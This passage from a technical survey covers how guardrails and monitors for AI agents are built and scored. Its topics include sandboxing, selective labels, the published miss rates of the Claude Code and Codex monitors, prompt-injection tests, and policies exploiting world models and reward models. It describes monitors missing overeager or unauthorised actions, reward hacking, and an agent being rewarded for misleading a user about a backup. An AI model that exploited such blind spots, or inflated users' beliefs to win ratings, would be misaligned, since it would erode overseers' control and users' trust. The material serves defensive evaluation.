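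GPT-5.5 labeled the training data in that study by annotating runs in which another model had simulated the tools. The guardrail therefore learned from GPT-5.5's assessments of simulated outcomes, although it was tested on separate benchmarks.

### Running the action in a sandbox

The guardrail in the last row of the table uses observations instead of forecasts. It runs each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and compares the result with the safety rules before deciding whether to allow the action in the real environment.

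The Qwen agent did no better with a sandbox than with normal forecasts, and the GLM agent's scores barely changed. The Gemini agent's adherence rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its completion rose slightly. A sandbox removes mistakes about what an action immediately does, but every agent still broke some rules. A later action can undo a precaution, and the available checks can miss a violation. The scores don't show how often each happened.

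*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer benefits with coding agents. Its system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command without network access and gives a language model a short report of the effects. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot. The researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command calls a tool that deletes or overwrites important files. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 35% to 94% for six existing systems, and blocked the necessary command in 1.0% of the harmless twins.

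Giving the model predicted effects instead of observed ones also reduced harm, but not false blocking. A forecast based on the command alone can't distinguish the twins. *Lumen-bench* (2026) gives an example of the opposite problem, a call that looks harmful but would change nothing because it filters job candidates by a field that no record contains.

Caper probably did well because the harm in these tasks was a missing or overwritten file, which a sandbox shows directly. Many HarnessAudit rules concern permissions and disclosure, where the same file operation can be allowed in one task and forbidden in another.

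Like the cloned disk in the first section, a sandbox can't show whether the user will need "backups_old" later. Restoring a snapshot also can't undo an email or a payment that has left the machine. *Cordon* (2026) describes a general trade-off between checking early, which can block an effect before it does damage, and checking later, which reveals more of what really happened but may come too late to prevent irreversible effects.

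### How accuracy can hide missed risks

Safety scores don't measure whether forecasts are right, so Zhao and colleagues also scored the forecasts. They gave seven models the history of a recorded run up to some action and asked whether that action or a particular later one would be risky. The later action was up to five ahead in digital tasks and up to two ahead in household tasks.

For several models, accuracy looked fairly steady as the forecasts reached further ahead, while recall fell sharply. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the truly risky actions that the model flags. The two can diverge when risky actions are rare, as these invented counts for 1,000 actions, 50 of them risky, show:

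| | Current action | Five actions later | A model that never warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky and flagged | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| Risky but missed | 10 | 35 | 50 |
| Harmless but flagged | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| Harmless and not flagged | 910 | 935 | 950 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 80% | 30% | 0% |

From the first column to the second, the model misses 25 more risky actions but raises 25 fewer false alarms, so its accuracy stays the same. A model that never warns about anything would have the same accuracy, so an overseer who looked only at accuracy could not tell it from either forecast.

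The decline varied by model. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, had fairly stable recall when it judged later actions directly, and some other models recovered at longer distances. Giving a model the full task rules could improve its recall without producing the best accuracy.

Missing a risk five actions ahead may not matter if the guardrail checks that action again before it runs. It matters more if an earlier step makes the harm hard to avoid. This test also doesn't cover harm that develops slowly after a single action, such as the loss of the backup folder. Checking more of the actions on the agent's list would not reveal that kind of harm.

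The correct answers in this test came from records of what the agent did next and whether it broke a rule, so Zhao and colleagues could score forecasts only for actions that had run. Running them was safe because the environments were simulated. On a real machine, a guardrail that blocks the deletion also prevents the outcome that would show whether its forecast was right.

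## Scoring a monitor when blocked actions never run

A monitor that blocks a deletion is in much the same position as a judge who refuses bail. The court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, explain why this makes it hard to compare judges with algorithms. The defendants with a recorded outcome are the ones a judge chose to release, not a random sample. The judge may also have reacted to something missing from the data, such as how the defendant behaved in court, so released defendants may be safer than detained ones with identical records. (The same five researchers examined bail decisions further in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, published in 2018.)

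*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the problem as a gap between two probabilities. An overseer wants P(Y | X), the chance of outcome Y given the recorded facts X, but the data supply only P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means the decision-maker let the case through. A monitor's log shows how often the deletions the monitor allowed did harm, and those probably do harm less often than deletions in general.

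### A thousand actions, fifty of them blocked

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and a monitor blocks 50. The other 950 run, and 10 of them turn out to be harmful. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it allows. Both depend on the 50 actions that never ran:

| Harmful actions among the 50 blocked | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
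|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 of 940 (0%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| 25 | 25 of 965 (2.6%) | 10 of 35 (29%) |
| 0 | 50 of 990 (5.1%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

The log is consistent with a monitor that catches five in six harmful actions and with one that has never caught any. The range for the false-alarm rate is narrower, but only because harmless actions are so common that 50 mistakes hardly affect it. Anywhere from 0% to 100% of the blocks could be false alarms. The count of 10 may also be too low, because some harm, like the loss of "backups_old", takes time to appear.

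An engineer can still use this log to score a stricter monitor. Suppose a new version would block the same 50 actions and 12 more, including 8 of the 10 harmful actions that the current monitor allowed. It would prevent 8 more harmful actions and raise 4 more false alarms, whatever the original 50 would have done. But the log can't justify switching to a more lenient version that would allow 20 of the 50, because nobody knows what those 20 would do.

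### Treating blocks as correct

The simplest remedy is to count every blocked action as harmful, as in the top row of the table. The monitor then has no false alarms by definition.

De-Arteaga and colleagues defend a narrower version. They train a model to predict human decisions, and accept a refusal as the correct label if the model gave the case less than a 5% chance of approval. This assumes that experts who consistently refuse one kind of case are right to do so. The reweighting methods of off-policy evaluation can't help with such cases, because there are no recorded outcomes to reweight.

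They tested the idea on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. The data recorded whether a child was later placed outside the home only for cases that a call worker had sent for investigation. Adding the refusals as labels changed little, because the model could confidently predict only a few of them. They also used a partly artificial version of the data, in which the confident refusals were made correct by design. In that version, a model trained only on investigated cases did badly on cases that workers had confidently turned away, and testing it only on investigated cases did not reveal this.

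The assumption is harder to defend for an automated monitor. Agreement among many call workers is some evidence of expertise, but a single model may block the same kind of command every time whether or not it should.

Leaving blocked cases out of the training data can also go wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example, which is easiest to follow as a lending problem. Every applicant would repay, but the bank's model rejects nine in ten of them, all of one type, so the bank sees repayments only from the other type. Retraining makes the model more confident that this other type repays and, because the model has only one adjustable number, more confident that the rejected type won't. If the bank could see everyone's outcomes, retraining would produce a model that accepts everyone. A monitor retrained only on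 the actions it allowed could likewise become more certain that a blocked command is dangerous without any new evidence of harm.

### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

If one reviewer would allow cases that another refuses, overseers can learn something about the refusals by combining their records. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) describe this situation among bail judges, patent examiners and child welfare investigators. Some are more lenient than others, and cases often reach them more or less at random, either to be fair or because of shift rotations.

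Suppose two people each review 1,000 randomly assigned actions from the same agent. The strict reviewer, whose record appears above, blocks 50 actions and allows 10 harmful ones. The lenient reviewer blocks 20 and allows 16 harmful ones. Because the assignment was random, both batches should contain about the same number of harmful actions. The strict reviewer must therefore have blocked about 6 more harmful actions than the lenient one, and about 24 more harmless ones.

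Nobody knows how many of the lenient reviewer's 20 blocks were right. The strict reviewer's 50 blocks therefore include between 6 and 26 harmful actions, which puts the miss rate between 28% and 63% instead of between 17% and 100%. (A real comparison would need far more actions, since the difference of 6 has a standard error of about 5.)

Lakkaraju and colleagues use a related method, contraction, to compare an algorithm with human decision-makers. In this example, the algorithm would start from the lenient reviewer's 980 allowed actions, whose outcomes are known, and remove the 30 it considers riskiest. With the lenient reviewer's 20 blocks, that makes 50 blocked actions, as many as the strict reviewer blocked. If fewer than 10 harmful actions remain, the algorithm did better than the strict reviewer. The comparison works even if the reviewers relied on facts missing from the log, but it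 needs random assignment and at least one fairly lenient reviewer.

These comparisons also assume that an action's outcome depends only on whether it ran. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a December 2025 commentary on a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, states a similar condition for trials of decision systems, that the outcome must not depend on how someone made the decision or on decisions about other cases. Agents can easily violate this condition, because a blocked agent may try to get the same result another way. Assigning whole sessions to reviewers, instead of single actions, would avoid much of the problem.

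An operator with an automated monitor can create the same comparison by randomly assigning sessions to a strict or lenient threshold. But the lenient threshold will let through some risky actions that the strict one would have stopped.

### Random release, bounds and sandboxes

The most direct way to learn about blocked actions is to let a random share of them run. This needs no assumption about the monitor's judgement, but the operator must be able to notice and tolerate any harm they cause.

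Wei works out when a lender should keep accepting applicants to learn from the outcomes, in the simple case where all applicants look alike. If the lender values future profits less than present ones, it should be lenient at first, because the information from a loan can make it worthwhile even when the estimated repayment rate is slightly too low for a profit. The best policy becomes stricter as evidence accumulates and may stop lending altogether. The lender then sees no more outcomes, so if it stopped because of early bad luck, it never finds out. If the lender instead maximises average profit over an unlimited future, the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting an applicant.

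Random release suits decisions like these, where a mistake costs a limited amount of money, better than deletions that nobody can reverse.

If nobody is willing to run the blocked actions, an overseer can report the full range of possible error rates, as in the table. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, take this approach to measures of accuracy and fairness. They can narrow the range to a single estimate if cases with the same recorded features have the same distribution of outcomes whether or not those outcomes were recorded, and if every kind of case had some chance of having its outcome recorded. The second condition fails for any command that the monitor always blocks, because the outcome of that command is never recorded.

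Outside knowledge can narrow the range. Valdrighi and colleagues put lower and upper limits on the probability of each unseen label and train their model against the worst case within those limits. Suppose we estimate from past incidents that between 40% and 90% of the 50 blocked actions would have been harmful. The miss rate is then between 18% and 33%, and the false-alarm rate between 0.5% and 3.1%. If the limits are wrong, the true rates may lie outside these ranges.

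Overseers can measure some of the missing outcomes in a sandbox. Caper, the coding-agent system in the previous section, already runs every command on a saved copy of the workspace before deciding whether to block it, so it could also record what each blocked command did. This assumes that the copy behaves like the real machine and that the harm would be visible there, which the loss of "backups_old" would not be.

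### Expert estimates of hidden outcomes

Experts can also estimate what a blocked action would have done. The best-documented use of such estimates comes from intensive care. Many people who survive a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. If doctors think a patient is very unlikely to recover, they may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then doesn't show whether the patient would have woken up.

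*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients treated at one American medical centre between 2010 and 2022. The outcome was clear for 1,068 of them. Of these, 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 342 were still unconscious at discharge or met the criteria for brain death.

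The other 1,429 patients had indeterminate outcomes. In 867 cases, this was because doctors had withdrawn life support. In the remaining 562, organ failure or another cardiac arrest had prevented anyone from seeing whether the patient's brain would recover.

An earlier clinical study had collected three to five expert estimates for each of the 1,429 patients. The experts worked independently, using anonymous case summaries, and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and survived to discharge if life support had continued. They chose from seven answers: no chance, up to 1%, 1–5%, 5–10%, 10–25%, 25–50% and over 50%.

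Shen and colleagues converted each answer to the number at the top of its range, or to 75% for the highest answer. They averaged these numbers for each patient and treated the average as a record of expert belief, not as the true outcome. Scoring the models with lower values from each range made little difference to how they compared.

### Scoring known and unknown outcomes separately

Shen and colleagues scored prediction models separately on the two groups, which they call a split evaluation. For patients with clear outcomes, they used two standard measures, AUROC and the Brier score. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who recovered a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. For the indeterminate patients,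 they measured the average distance between the model's prediction and the experts' average.

They trained neural networks to minimise

loss = error on clear outcomes + λ × mean squared distance from the experts' averages

where λ sets how much the experts' views count. A second setting, ω, gives extra weight to patients who clearly did not recover. The table shows three of the 42 combinations they tried:

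| Training | AUROC | Brier score | Distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear outcomes only (ω = 1, λ = 0) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate alignment with experts (ω = 8, λ = 0.5) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong alignment with experts (ω = 32, λ = 4) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three models had almost the same AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. But the model trained only on clear outcomes differed from the experts by 41 percentage points on average, and gave the indeterminate patients much higher chances of recovery than the other two models did. Someone who tested it only on patients with clear outcomes would not have noticed these differences.

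The model that agreed more closely with the experts predicted outcomes less accurately. Of the patients with clear outcomes, 68% recovered, so a model that predicted 68% for everyone would have a Brier score of about 0.218. The moderately aligned model scored slightly worse than that, and the strongly aligned one scored far worse because it also gave low chances of recovery to patients who had recovered.

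The trade-off probably arises because the two kinds of label conflict for patients who look alike in the data. In the most severe coma category, where patients had lost brainstem reflexes, about 63 of the 299 patients with clear outcomes recovered, or 21%. Two thirds of the indeterminate patients were in the same category, yet most expert estimates of the chance of recovery for the indeterminate group were 1% or lower.

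Doctors may have withdrawn life support from patients who were worse off in ways the model's nine clinical variables don't record. If so, the experts are right, and 21% is far too optimistic for these patients. Or the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment. These data can't show which explanation is correct, so Shen and colleagues treat the balance between the two scores as a choice the model's users have to make openly.

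### Why disagreement need not be error

For 518 of the indeterminate patients, every expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or lower, and for 225 every expert put it above 1%. For the other 686, almost half of the total, the experts disagreed about whether it was above 1%. Shen and colleagues chose this threshold because small differences near it can affect whether treatment continues.

Experts in the hospital study could disagree without anyone making a mistake, whereas disagreement over how to label a photograph of a cat usually means that someone did. No one observed what would have happened if life support had continued, and a case summary may not settle it. One expert might reasonably estimate a 1% chance of recovery and another 3%. Even if the patient had stayed on life support and recovered, that single outcome would hardly show which estimate was better. Some of the 686 disagreements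 may be this small.

Averaging can hide larger disagreements. If three experts answer "no chance", "up to 1%" and "25–50%", the study's method gives an average of 17%, which matches none of their answers. The individual answers are therefore worth keeping.

An overseer could score a monitor in the same way, using real outcomes for the actions it allowed and expert estimates for those it blocked. If experts' probabilities of harm for the 50 blocked actions add up to 30, the monitor missed 10 of an estimated 40 harmful actions, or 25%. But if the experts distrust a command for the same reasons the monitor blocked it, they may overestimate the harm that blocking prevented.

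### Published error rates for coding agents

Developers have begun to publish error rates for the monitors in their coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that replaces the user's approval of potentially risky actions. A fast filter checks each action, and a slower model reconsiders those the filter flags. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's agent Codex. The monitor reviews only actions that would go beyond a restricted workspace. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions, it reviewed 720 and refused 7.

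The published tests used several kinds of labels. "Overeager" actions go beyond what the user authorised, and prompt injections are instructions an attacker has planted in text the agent reads.

| Test cases | Error rate | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: 10,000 actions in employees' sessions | 0.4% false alarms | Ordinary use, apparently presumed harmless |
| Claude Code: 52 overeager actions in real sessions | 17% missed | An employee refused the action, or someone flagged it later |
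| Claude Code: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed | Harmful by design |
| Codex: real requests that users had approved | 0.9% refused | The user's approval |
| Codex: synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% missed | Harmful by design |
| Codex: synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% missed | Harmful by design |

Neither company reports running blocked actions to see what they would have done. For the 10,000 ordinary actions, Anthropic seems to have counted every block as a mistake, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. If some of those blocks were justified, the actual false-alarm rate is below 0.4%.

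The 17% miss rate is less certain. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that someone noticed. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of these cases, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A reviewer can judge consent by reading the session, without knowing what the action would have done. This avoids much of the selective labels problem, but it doesn't establish whether the action would have caused harm, since an unauthorised deletion may be harmless and an authorised one may destroy something the user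 needs.

The researchers decided in advance which actions in the synthetic cases were harmful, but even these labels can be debatable. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering among the prompt injections, the miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8%. They explain that most of the missed cases were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

User approval is a doubtful label too, as an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it only about 5% of the time.

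The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, if users often approve dangerous commands, the 0.9% figure for Codex will count some correct refusals as false alarms. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate of its own, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also looked at actual harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. These figures are weak evidence of how common such harm is in ordinary sessions, and users who chose the monitor may have been doing different work.

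Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test agents that use a browser and other tools. With the monitor on, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But only 0.09% had succeeded on average without the monitor, so it had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent stress test of Claude Code that found much worse results. Claude Opus labelled 253 actions, and people checked its labels. The monitor missed 81% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 20% of the authorised ones. Some of the missed actions were of types that Claude Code allows without sending them to the monitor, but the miss rate was still 70% among the actions it should have checked. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so these rates can't be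 compared directly with Anthropic's 17%.

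## How trained systems exploit labels nobody can check

A monitor's error rates depend on which actions the agent proposes. Training changes those actions by making highly rated behaviour more common, even when the rating is wrong. A monitor that is rarely wrong about ordinary behaviour can therefore be wrong about much of what the agent learns from its ratings. If nobody can check the outcomes, nothing in the training data contradicts the false ratings.

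### Three kinds of error to exploit

If training has taught an agent to delete folders like "backups_old" too readily, the fault could lie in the world model, the reward model or the labeler's beliefs.

| Where the error is | With the backup folder | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated world | The simulated search always finds a second copy | Success in simulation rises, while success in real trials stalls or falls |
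| The reward model | A report with the words "backup verified" gets a high score even if the agent verified nothing | The score rises, while careful people rate the same behaviour no higher |
| The labeller's beliefs | The agent claims that a second copy exists, and the user believes it | People's ratings rise, while accuracy on questions with known answers does not |

A check that exposes one of these errors can miss another. A careful person who watches an imagined video can correct a reward model's wrong score for it, but can't correct the world model's error if the video wrongly shows a grasp succeeding.

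### Why imperfect world models reverse some rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation of a world model as a reversed ranking. Let J(π) be the value of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its value in the world model. The world model is exploitable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

For example, deleting the folder is actually worth 0.3 on average, and asking the user first is worth 0.7. In a world model where a second copy always turns up, deleting is worth 1 and asking is worth 0.8, so deleting wrongly appears to be the better action.

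The paper's main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an "open subset". This means some policy together with every policy that differs from it only by small changes in the action probabilities. On any such set, the real environment and the world model either rank all policies identically or disagree in the way just defined. (The theorem leaves out models in which every policy has the same value.)

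The proof compares the direction of change in a policy's action probabilities that raises its value fastest in each model. If the two directions differ, some change raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other. A small step along that change and a small step against it give two policies that the models rank in opposite order. If the directions agree throughout the open subset, they agree for all policies, because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and the two models' rankings are then identical.

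A small disagreement is enough. Suppose an agent decides whether to delete logs and caches. Deleting the logs is really worth 1 and deleting the caches 2, but the world model confuses how much space they free and has the values the other way round. Compare two policies:

| Chance of deleting logs | Chance of deleting caches | Real value | Value in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
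| 40% | 60% | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The second policy is better in reality but looks worse in the world model. Excluding bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies. For example, deleting logs 98% of the time and caches 99% of the time is better in reality than deleting logs 99% of the time and caches 98% of the time, but the world model again ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

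But a reversal may do no harm. In this example, the best policy in both models is to delete everything, so training in the world model would still produce the right policy, whereas with the backup folder it would produce the wrong one. The theorem doesn't distinguish these cases, because it shows only that a reversal exists, not that training will find it or that it will be large.

The same theorem covers two reward functions in one environment, so it applies to a reward model that differs from what people want. It doesn't cover an overseer who only chooses between a few finished policies, because a small set may contain no reversal. However, the paper gives no simple condition for ruling one out.

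### How far ahead a policy can safely plan

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε. A world model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks the wrong way round by more than ε, when the real difference between them is also more than ε. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, no such pair exists as long as

1 / (1 − γ) ≤ H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

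The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 10 when γ = 0.9. The model error δ is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the predicted and true next-state distributions. If δ is 0.01, the predicted probability of any event is off by at most one percentage point.

With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. The model has to become 100 times more accurate for the policy to plan about ten times further ahead. A rougher rule, easier to remember, is that a horizon is safe if it is below √(ε/δ).

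The requirement is very strict for the backup folder. Rewards range from −20 to +1, so a tolerance of 0.2 becomes 0.2/21, or about 0.0095, on the formula's scale. With γ = 0.9, δ can be at most about 0.0001. This means no predicted probability could be off by more than about 0.01 percentage points, but the simulator that always finds a second copy is off by ten percentage points. Lowering γ to 0.5 would allow a larger error, but the loss of an only copy ten weeks later would then count for almost nothing.

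Actual reversals can be much smaller than the formula's limit. The paper compares the two for pairs of models of a three-state task, using policies that vary in only one probability. With γ = 0.9, two pairs with errors of 0.81 and 0.64 had reversals of 0.66 and 4.35, against limits of 8.79 and 8.52. A pair with an error of 0.14 had no reversal, although the limit was 5.58. The formula can't be tightened in general, because a specially built example reaches the limit. The formula also applies only to tasks with finitely many states and actions, and nobody can measure the worst-case error of a video world model.

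### False successes during training

Robot policies trained inside a world model can learn from its errors. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained policies inside a video world model and tested them in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks. The world model sometimes showed a successful grasp for actions that failed when carried out. During training, the success rate inside the world model could keep rising while the rate in LIBERO lagged.

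The gap grows partly because errors build up over long rollouts, and partly because training shifts the policy toward actions that were rare in the world model's data.

Training in imagination still helped. The full method started with a policy trained on one demonstration per task and raised its average success across four groups of tasks from 40.5% to 69.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of LIBERO trajectories reached only 44.6%. A world model can therefore be useful even if the policy can exploit it, as long as most of what the policy learns from it is true.

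*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built on the same approach. On LIBERO's Object tasks, a policy trained without the paper's safeguard succeeded 54.2% of the time after 120 training steps but 49.6% after 200. This drop would be expected if the policy had begun to exploit the simulator, though a single drop of that size could also be noise.

A text simulator can produce a false reward in one line. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) used a language model both to play the text adventure Detective and to simulate the game's replies. When the player tried to dance in a closet, the simulator returned a message that dancing was impossible there, followed by a notice that the score had risen by ten points. The player inferred that amusing actions earn points and tried singing next.

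No training took place between those two moves. The player chose its next action using a history that already included the false reward. If the simulation continues, every later decision depends on a game that doesn't exist.

### Limiting the damage from a faulty simulator

Several defences reduce how much a policy learns from simulator errors. The table shows measured results for four of them. The first two rows give game scores out of 100, and the others give success rates in LIBERO.

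| Defence | Failure it addresses | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decisions per rollout instead of up to 100 (Gou and colleagues) | Errors that build up over a long rollout | 42.7 | 71.8 |
| One decision and no simulated reply, instead of two decisions (Gou and colleagues) | Any error in the simulated reply | 71.8 | 82.9 |
| Starting some rollouts near critical moments (Jiang and colleagues) | Errors that build up before the critical moment | 79.7% | 82.5% |
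| Updating the world model with the new policy's trajectories (Jiang and colleagues) | Actions that were rare in the original data | 77.5% | 82.5% |

In experiments by Gou and colleagues, training on shorter simulated rollouts preserved more of a language model's improvement. The model first played each game repeatedly with its past attempts in view, which raised its score on Detective from 31.3 to 90.8. The researchers then trained a copy to make the same decisions without seeing those attempts. Training on decisions generated in long simulated games preserved 19% of the improvement. Training on two decisions from a recorded point in a real game, with one simulated reply between them, preserved 68%, and training on a single decision from a recorded point preserved 87%.

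Across five games, a single decision preserved 84% of the improvement on average, compared with 57% for two. The game Acorncourt was an exception to the pattern, since the version with a simulated reply scored 53.6 there and the version without one scored 34.9. The researchers tested long rollouts only on Detective.

A short rollout can also end before delayed harm appears. A label for what happens afterward has to come from another source, such as a forecast, which can be wrong too.

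Jiang and colleagues began some rollouts shortly before the point where the policy often failed, instead of shortening the whole task. The world model received recorded images up to the starting point, so it didn't have to generate the approach before predicting the grasp. The gain was a modest 2.8 percentage points. The method also requires knowing roughly where failures happen, and they chose one starting point for each task based on the original policy's behaviour.

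**Updating the world model.** The two versions of the world model compared in the table both used 2,500 LIBERO trajectories, including 1,500 from the original policy. Adding another 1,000 from that policy raised success by only 1.7 points, whereas adding 1,000 from the partly trained policy raised it by 6.7. What the data covered mattered more than the amount, as in the earlier comparison of robot play with human demonstrations. After the update with the partly trained policy's trajectories, success in the world model also agreed better with success in LIBERO.

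The full method improved results on physical robots too. On one robot arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, and on a less precise arm from 15.5% to 28.9%. Each task had 30 trials. These tests don't separate the effects of the individual defences.

**Penalising disagreement.** An engineer can train several world models on the same data and subtract a penalty where their predictions differ:

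penalised return = average predicted return − λ × standard deviation of the predictions

Suppose four of five world models give a 99% chance that a second copy exists, and the fifth gives the correct 90%. Deletion is worth 0.80 on average and asking 0.77, so the policy would delete. The standard deviation is 0.25 for deletion but only 0.04 for asking, because a missing copy matters much less if the agent asks. With λ = 1, the value of deletion falls to 0.55 and the value of asking to 0.74, so the policy asks.

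MOReL, a method from 2020, instead sends the policy to a state it can't leave whenever the model is too uncertain about a transition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that MOReL has strong guarantees about how close the resulting policy comes to the best one.

Disagreement between models can't reveal a mistake they all share. If the data came from an agent that deleted only folders with a second copy, all five models might give 99%. The penalty would then be zero, and deletion would score higher, 0.93 to 0.79.

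**Scoring the video's reliability.** Chen and colleagues trained a separate model to detect unreliable video. To create its training data, they ran recorded robot actions through the world model and compared each generated segment of eight frames with what the cameras had really recorded. The detector learned to predict the size of the mismatch, as a hallucination score H from 0 to 1, without seeing the real frames. During policy training, the reward R for a segment becomes

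(1 − αH) × R

where α sets the strength of the discount.

People judged 18 of 50 test segments to be hallucinated. The detector gave a hallucinated segment a higher score than a faithful one 94% of the time (95% interval: 86% to 99%). A standard measure of image quality ranked such pairs correctly only 31% of the time, so the better-looking segments were, if anything, more likely to be hallucinated.

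The effect on the policy was mixed. These are the success rates after 200 training steps with α = 0.3:

| LIBERO tasks | Without the discount | With the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |

With α = 1, success on the Goal tasks was 66.2%, but the researchers chose that value after testing several on the same tasks. The comparison policy was also weak. On the Object tasks, Jiang and colleagues had reported 76.2% even without updating their world model, possibly because they trained for longer. On a physical robot, the policy trained with the discount succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and the comparison method in 29, a difference too small to show much.

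The formula may explain why the benefit is limited. With α = 0.3, even a segment with the worst possible score keeps 70% of its reward. A failure gets none, so the policy still gets more reward for a false success. The discount helps mainly when the policy has a believable success to learn from instead.

### Reward models that pay for failure

A reward model can also be wrong about an outcome that is clearly visible. In earlier sections, the score for a research plan kept rising after a stronger judge's score had stalled, and an agent earned a bonus for eating apples by turning away from them. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, found similar errors in reward models for generated robot videos. High scores went to videos in which:

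- blur, shadow or an obstruction hid a defect
- almost nothing moved
- the background had lost its detail
- the robot appeared to follow the instruction but broke the laws of physics.

When the researchers trained video models against two standard reward models, neither the scores nor the videos improved much, so their evidence of exploitation comes from individual videos rather than a rising reward. Both reward models gave positive scores to all 60 test clips that showed a failure or hid the result. This count somewhat overstates the problem for reward models that grade on a scale, because a training method that compares several clips only requires failures to score lower than successes.

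Their alternative starts with a multimodal model that describes a video without seeing the instruction, which makes it less likely to report what it expected to see. The instruction then provides a fixed list of requirements. The model checks doubtful moments again, with help from software that tracks motion, and grades task completion T, physical plausibility P and visual quality V. The basic reward is

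(0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

A complete failure in a clear, plausible video has T = 0, P = 1 and V = 1, and scores 0.30. A partial success with major physical defects and poor images has T = 0.45, P = 0.25 and V = 0.3, and scores about 0.25. With this formula alone, a policy would score higher by failing completely in a clear, plausible video than by partly succeeding in a flawed one.

A further rule, the failure gate, sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows a failure or the essential part isn't visible. With everything else unchanged, the gate cut wrongly rewarded clips from 48 of 60 to none with one underlying model, and from 51 to 3 with another. It did not increase the number of clips that showed real progress but received no reward.

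These figures are probably optimistic. Li and colleagues had revised the system through 16 versions using the same videos, and the correct answers came from automatic labels, not from people. The gate also checks only what the video shows, so it can't catch a world model that generates a convincing video of a success that wouldn't really happen.

Another defence is to ask people to label the behaviour that the reward model currently rates highest, as ReQueST does. This finds errors where a policy is most likely to exploit them, but only if people can recognise the behaviour as bad.

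### When the labeller is misled

A labeller who can't see everything has to guess the rest. Suppose a user values the deletion of "backups_old" at 1 if a second copy exists and -6 if it doesn't, and rates the deletion by its expected value. If the user thinks there is a 90% chance that a second copy exists, the rating is 0.3. If the agent's report raises that belief to 99%, the rating rises to 0.93, although the disk is the same. Training on such ratings rewards the agent for changing the user's belief.

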